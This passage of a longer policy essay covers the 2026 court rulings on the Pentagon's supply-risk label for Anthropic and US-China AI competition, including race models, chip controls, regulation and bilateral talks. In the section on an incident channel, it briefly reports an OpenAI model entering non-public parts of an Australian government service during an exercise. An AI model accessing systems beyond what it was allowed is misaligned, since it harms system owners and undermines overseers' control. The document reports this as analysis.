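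A buyer's right to decide how to use a product doesn't oblige anyone to sell it. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the Pentagon could simply not buy Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That works as long as other suppliers are willing to sell. If every capable developer refused, a few companies would in effect be setting military policy. OpenAI says companies should help inform these decisions, "not make them alone", and supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

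### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
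| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused the contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. The ban came a day after Amodei publicly explained his refusal, and Michael's memo justifying the designation cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from all dealings with the company, which the government conceded.

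The government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude to enforce its own moral views. Lin found no reasonable basis for this fear. Anthropic cannot access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before using it. Testing might miss a hidden fault, but the government accepted that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

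The appeals court in Washington considered a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic could "manipulate" Claude under that law by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety and acted only when the company refused its terms.

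Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" appears in the law alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so it should cover only deliberate subversion. Otherwise, the government could designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. The majority's reasoning could also apply to other AI developers, since they train models to refuse some requests too.

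The courts' disagreement about motive is hard to settle because Anthropic refused the contract term and criticised the Pentagon at almost the same time. Lin noted that the company had kept the same limits for two years without trouble, but the Pentagon had not demanded their removal before. Her stronger point was that the government said it would have feared tampering even if Anthropic had signed. If so, signing would not have removed the risk that supposedly justified the ban.

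Anthropic asked the appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, noting that it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

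### Did rivals replace Claude at once?

In the two-developer example, a careful company immediately loses customers to a less careful one. OpenAI's quick deal fits this prediction, and one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

But the military took longer to stop using Claude. It used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). WTOP's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026) reports that after Lin temporarily blocked the ban in March, the administration allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude. News reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Anthropic's cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos Preview. By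 November, Michael said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities".

The delay shows that a supplier has some bargaining power when its product is hard to replace. The government was least willing to give up Anthropic's technology where that technology had a clear lead, and Armstrong and colleagues' model similarly predicts that a leader can be more cautious. Officials also disagreed with one another. In September a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

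### What Anthropic lost and gained

A $200 million contract was a small loss for Anthropic, but Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing business with the company threatened a much larger one. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company told the California court that the full restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and it has since said the ban cost it billions (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). No court has confirmed the amount.

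The difference affects whether a developer can afford to refuse. Suppose military contracts provide 2% of its revenue. If the military simply stops buying, the developer breaks even if its stance increases its other business by about 2%. If the military also drives away contractors and other agencies, and the developer loses 30% of its revenue in total, its remaining business has to grow by about 43% to break even.

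In court, the government described a narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. Its lawyers said that the designation under the defence code would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley. But companies unsure what the ban covers may still avoid Claude altogether, so a ban can lose the supplier more business than its legal terms require.

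Anthropic prospered despite the ban. The appeals court noted that investors had since reportedly valued it at over $900 billion, and its November share offering raised about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. Strong demand for AI may explain most of this growth. Some customers may have chosen Claude because Anthropic did not give in, but the company's overall growth does not reveal how many. A smaller developer with one main customer might not survive a similar ban.

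### Looser standards for military AI

A use can be lawful even if the system is not reliable enough for it. Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that the push to adopt AI quickly is weakening the standards the military normally applies. They published this months before the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses".

Defence engineers normally follow standards such as MIL-STD-882, which requires them to eliminate hazards where possible, reduce those that remain and compare the remaining risk with defined acceptable levels. Khlaaf and Myers West trace this approach to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought engineers should estimate such risks and society should decide which to accept.

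Nobody has agreed on a comparable limit for general-purpose AI models. Khlaaf and Myers West write that AI companies use their own tests instead, and borrow engineering terms such as "safety case" without meeting the same requirements. Supporters of rapid adoption justify this by pointing to competition with China. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that the result could be a "race to the bottom" that leaves the military with unreliable systems that enemies can exploit.

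The Pentagon tests Claude by giving it realistic tasks and comparing its answers with those of other models and people, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. Rare failures are also hard to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, in conditions close to real operations.

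Khlaaf and Myers West did not measure how often military AI systems fail or compare the Pentagon's decisions before and after developers began competing for its contracts. They therefore make a stronger case that a standard is missing than that competition removed it. Secrecy makes competition's effect harder to measure, though a Senate bill mentioned in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* deals with incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

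Khlaaf and Myers West share Hegseth's objection to technology companies deciding how much risk the public should accept, but they want elected representatives and regulators to set limits that bind the military as well as its suppliers. Under the Pentagon's clause, a supplier can't refuse a lawful use on the grounds that its product is too unreliable, and no agreed limit on failures would stop the military from going ahead.

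## The United States and China

Supporters of rapid military adoption of AI point to competition with China, and American companies use the same argument against regulation. Regulators can enforce a minimum level of safety on competing companies (the FAA can ground an airliner, and California can suspend a robotaxi permit), but no higher authority can do this to the American or Chinese government. Foreigners also have little hope of compensation if either government's AI harms them.

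Governments also have more at stake than companies. A company that falls behind loses money and can leave the market, as Uber did, but a government may fear for its country's security. However, governments, unlike companies, can agree to slow down without violating antitrust law.

If the United States and China made an agreement on AI, each would find it hard to check that the other was keeping it. Outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has similar access to both countries' military systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would promote secrecy, leave less time for research on controlling very capable AI and make it harder for the two countries to do that research together. It also cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. An agreement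 between two governments would not bind all of these projects.

### A race between two states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. The first to use a new technology successfully wins, but using it can cause a disaster that harms both. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, e measures enmity. It is always below 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

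Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. Both states can see both levels. A state's level limits how powerful a version of the technology it can deploy. A state that uses the most powerful version it can build is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 2 can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3 the technology is safe and always works, so both states have some reason to wait.

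A simplified example, which leaves out further research, shows when a state that is behind will gamble. In each attempt, the leader has a 19% chance of winning and a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The laggard has equally powerful technology but understands it less well, so its chances are 15% and 5%. States keep trying until the race ends, and if both try in the same period, chance decides who goes first.

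| | Disaster | Leader wins | Laggard wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader tries | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Both try | 15% | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Both try after the laggard has caught up | 5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |

If the laggard joins in, the chance of disaster rises by 10 percentage points and the leader's chance of winning halves. Let e be how bad the leader's victory would be for the laggard, relative to a disaster. Joining is worthwhile for the laggard if 0.475 × e is more than 0.10, so it joins when e is above about 0.21. In that case, helping the laggard catch up would reduce the risk of disaster from 15% to 5%, because it would no longer be using technology it barely understood.

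If the laggard's attempts had only a 2% chance of winning, it would hold back unless enmity (e) was above about 0.70. Helping such a laggard can make the race more dangerous, because it may then have something worth deploying before anyone has made the technology safe. Stafford and colleagues conclude that closing the gap reduces the risk only if enmity is high and the laggard already has a reasonable chance of winning by cutting corners.

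In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a close race is always the most dangerous. Catching up in their model makes a team more competitive but no safer, whereas here a state that learns more can achieve the same power at lower risk. Neither model is based on data about real states.

### When safer technology leads to more risk

Safety research can also increase the danger in the model. The table shows the least dangerous stable outcome in one of Stafford and colleagues' numerical examples, where e is 0.3 and one state starts behind.

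| Chance of disaster each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Both always use their most powerful version |
| About 17% to 20% | The laggard waits and the leader uses a weaker version; if they draw level, both use their most powerful version |
| Above about 20% | Both wait; if they draw level, both use a weaker version |

Research that cut the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to use it, and the overall chance of disaster would rise. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Further improvements would then reduce the overall risk, since the states would already be using that version. Risk compensation is less of a problem when enmity is high, because the states are willing to deploy dangerous technology anyway.

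They suggest that scientists sometimes wait to share safety research until it greatly reduces the danger, or work on making less powerful versions safer. One of their examples is fully autonomous weapons, which armies have held back from using partly because they fear terrible mistakes. A modest improvement in reliability might remove that restraint while leaving most of the danger. The argument applies less to chatbots and coding agents, which companies in both countries have already released.

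Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their results as advice to help or hinder one side. Reducing enmity may work better, and it never increases the risk in their model. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager examine a bargain in which the leader shares other technical discoveries if the laggard gives up a dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully and checks that they are not building weapons. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small.

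### American controls on chips

The United States has tried to widen its lead over China. In 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. That year's CHIPS and Science Act subsidised American chip factories on condition that the recipients did not build new factories in China for the most advanced chips.

The Trump administration later allowed some chip sales to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that China had ordered few H200s because it was developing its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind".

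On November 16 the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, where they had been renting computing power. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A bill in Congress could go further by stopping foreign companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML from supplying or servicing chipmaking equipment in China (UA.News' *US and EU to resume talks on China*).

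In the model by Stafford and colleagues, US controls on chip exports would reduce the risk if they left China too far behind to compete. But China's best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only months, so China looks more like the model's capable laggard, which takes risks. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators argue that further controls will only speed up the country's efforts to become self-sufficient. The controls may still have slowed China's progress, since nobody knows how good its models would be with unrestricted access to Nvidia's best chips.

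### Federal resistance to AI rules

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, calling its requirements "onerous" and a threat to "American technological leadership". In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off.

The administration and its allies in Congress also tried to override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, who supported the ban, argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding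 from states with rules his administration considered too burdensome. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's safety law for frontier developers took effect the following month.

In March 2025, Google urged the US government to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI told it that state rules could weaken the economy and national security. Anthropic asked it to remove regulatory barriers to deploying AI quickly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites these submissions as evidence that companies use the rivalry with China to avoid oversight.

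By November 2026, Trump had softened his position slightly. After meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, he said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars in value (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). At the same summit, he said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

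### Chinese checks on public services

A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public faces more checks than an American one. China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require companies to register their algorithms with the government, undergo security assessments and keep content consistent with "core socialist values". Regulators first proposed a licence for every service and a requirement that generated content be accurate, but dropped both from the final version.

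In 2024, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued a technical document on how companies should test their models. They need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The document lists 31 risks, including calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and leaks of personal data. It omits helping someone build a biological weapon and losing control of a model. TC260 discusses these dangers in a separate, non-binding framework.

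The two countries therefore concentrate on different dangers:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Government check before a general chatbot's public launch | No general requirement | Registration and security assessment |
| Main concerns of the rules | Misleading claims, harm to minors and, in some states, catastrophic risk | Illegal or politically sensitive content, discrimination and privacy |
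| Duty to publish a plan for catastrophic risks | Large developers in California, and from January 2027 in New York and Illinois | None in the 2023 rules |

Companies tend to do the safety work their government demands. This helps explain why Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published full safety frameworks, although their public services face official checks that ChatGPT does not face in the United States.

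The Chinese rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company's internal research or copies of open-weight models that people run abroad, so they do little to protect people elsewhere from hackers who use these models.

### Must a country drop its rules to win?

Abiri calls the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that giving up oversight makes sense only if three assumptions are true.

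Supporters of racing assume that the faster country will gain a lasting lead. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But even a short lead can be valuable, as it was for the defenders who got early access to Claude Mythos Preview. That lead helped because Anthropic restricted access to the model, which a developer racing for customers might not have done.

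Supporters also assume that rules slow innovation. Abiri responds that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that environmental standards helped create electric carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. He cites a review of research that found environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is weak evidence about AI, where the burden depends greatly on the type of rule. California's disclosure duties, for example, are much lighter than the regulatory review that has delayed PilotEye for years.

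The third assumption is that winning the race without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri argues that it instead gives adversaries better tools for disinformation, makes biological weapons easier to build and encourages countries to deploy AGI they cannot control. Bessent, by contrast, says that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead.

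Both arguments depend on how quickly AI abilities spread. If they spread quickly, an American lead won't last, but American rules also can't stop an attacker from using a Chinese model. Abiri's evidence is therefore stronger support for rules that cover both countries than for American rules alone. American rules can still prevent harm from American companies' products and accidents.

China is a partial test of the claim that regulating AI means falling behind. It has kept its checks on public AI services since 2023, and its developers have still come within months of the leaders. But these checks mostly affect product launches, and restrictions on training could slow a developer much more. Abiri also notes that scholars see fear of falling behind as a reason China relaxed its 2023 draft rules. He acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial, because the government does not publish its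 internal debates.

### One race or two?

Even if rules slow developers, the slower country loses a race only if both countries are pursuing the same goal. Chinese policy strongly emphasizes spreading AI through the economy. In August 2025 the government set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI-enabled devices and software agents by 2027. According to TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*, an industry ministry official said in December 2026 that more than 30% of large manufacturers were using AI. Pogled.info's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона* reports that the government has also supported 106 industry groups that are building data sets for AI.

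A factory that uses AI to find defects does not need the most capable model, and its success doesn't make Americans less safe. If China wanted only to use AI in ways like this, both countries could achieve their aims. China's shortage of advanced chips also makes it harder for its companies to compete in training the largest models.

However, the same official promised support for advanced chips and basic algorithms. In 2018 Xi urged China to occupy the "high ground" in critical AI technologies, and in 2025 he called AI a strategic technology. Chinese developers compete with American ones for customers around the world, and both countries' militaries are adopting AI. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its enemies.

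The evidence fits several overlapping contests better than a single race. Judged by Stafford and colleagues' model, the military contest is the most worrying, because enmity is highest there and each side has the most to hide. The danger in that model depends on how badly each state thinks it would suffer if the other won, so mistaken beliefs about a race could be as dangerous as a real one. Bessent, for example, has said that the United States "must stay ahead".

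A race to the bottom would also require each government to lower its safety effort in response to the other. The United States fits this description better than China does. American officials have openly cited China as a reason to reject rules, whereas China relaxed its draft rules but kept checks that the United States has never introduced.

### Talks between the two governments

In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Little cooperation followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The two governments then agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Both were worried about terrorists and criminals misusing the technology, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

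In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argued Washington would also learn about China's progress and weaknesses from talks. That is a good reason for the United States to take part, but it gives China a reason to reveal less.

The first dialogue took place in September, during trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng led it. Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to hold another round in November and create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

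Such a channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. During an internal exercise in June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. If a model did the same to a Chinese government system, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack. But the two governments have not publicly defined a reportable incident or said who will staff the channel or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

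A Chinese commentary, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggested that the next round of talks settle questions such as deadlines for reporting and consequences for failing to report. Bessent expected the two sides to discuss how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Abiri proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system.

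Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to VOA, neither government put this in a written statement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Liao warned that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

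Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the governments had scheduled their next AI dialogue for November 27. None of the agreements they have announced limits what either country may develop or how fast. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk. If so, a narrowing lead could make Trump less willing to talk just as the risks of competition increased.

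The two armed forces also met in November to discuss crisis communication and how to prevent dangerous encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). They are negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree with each other.
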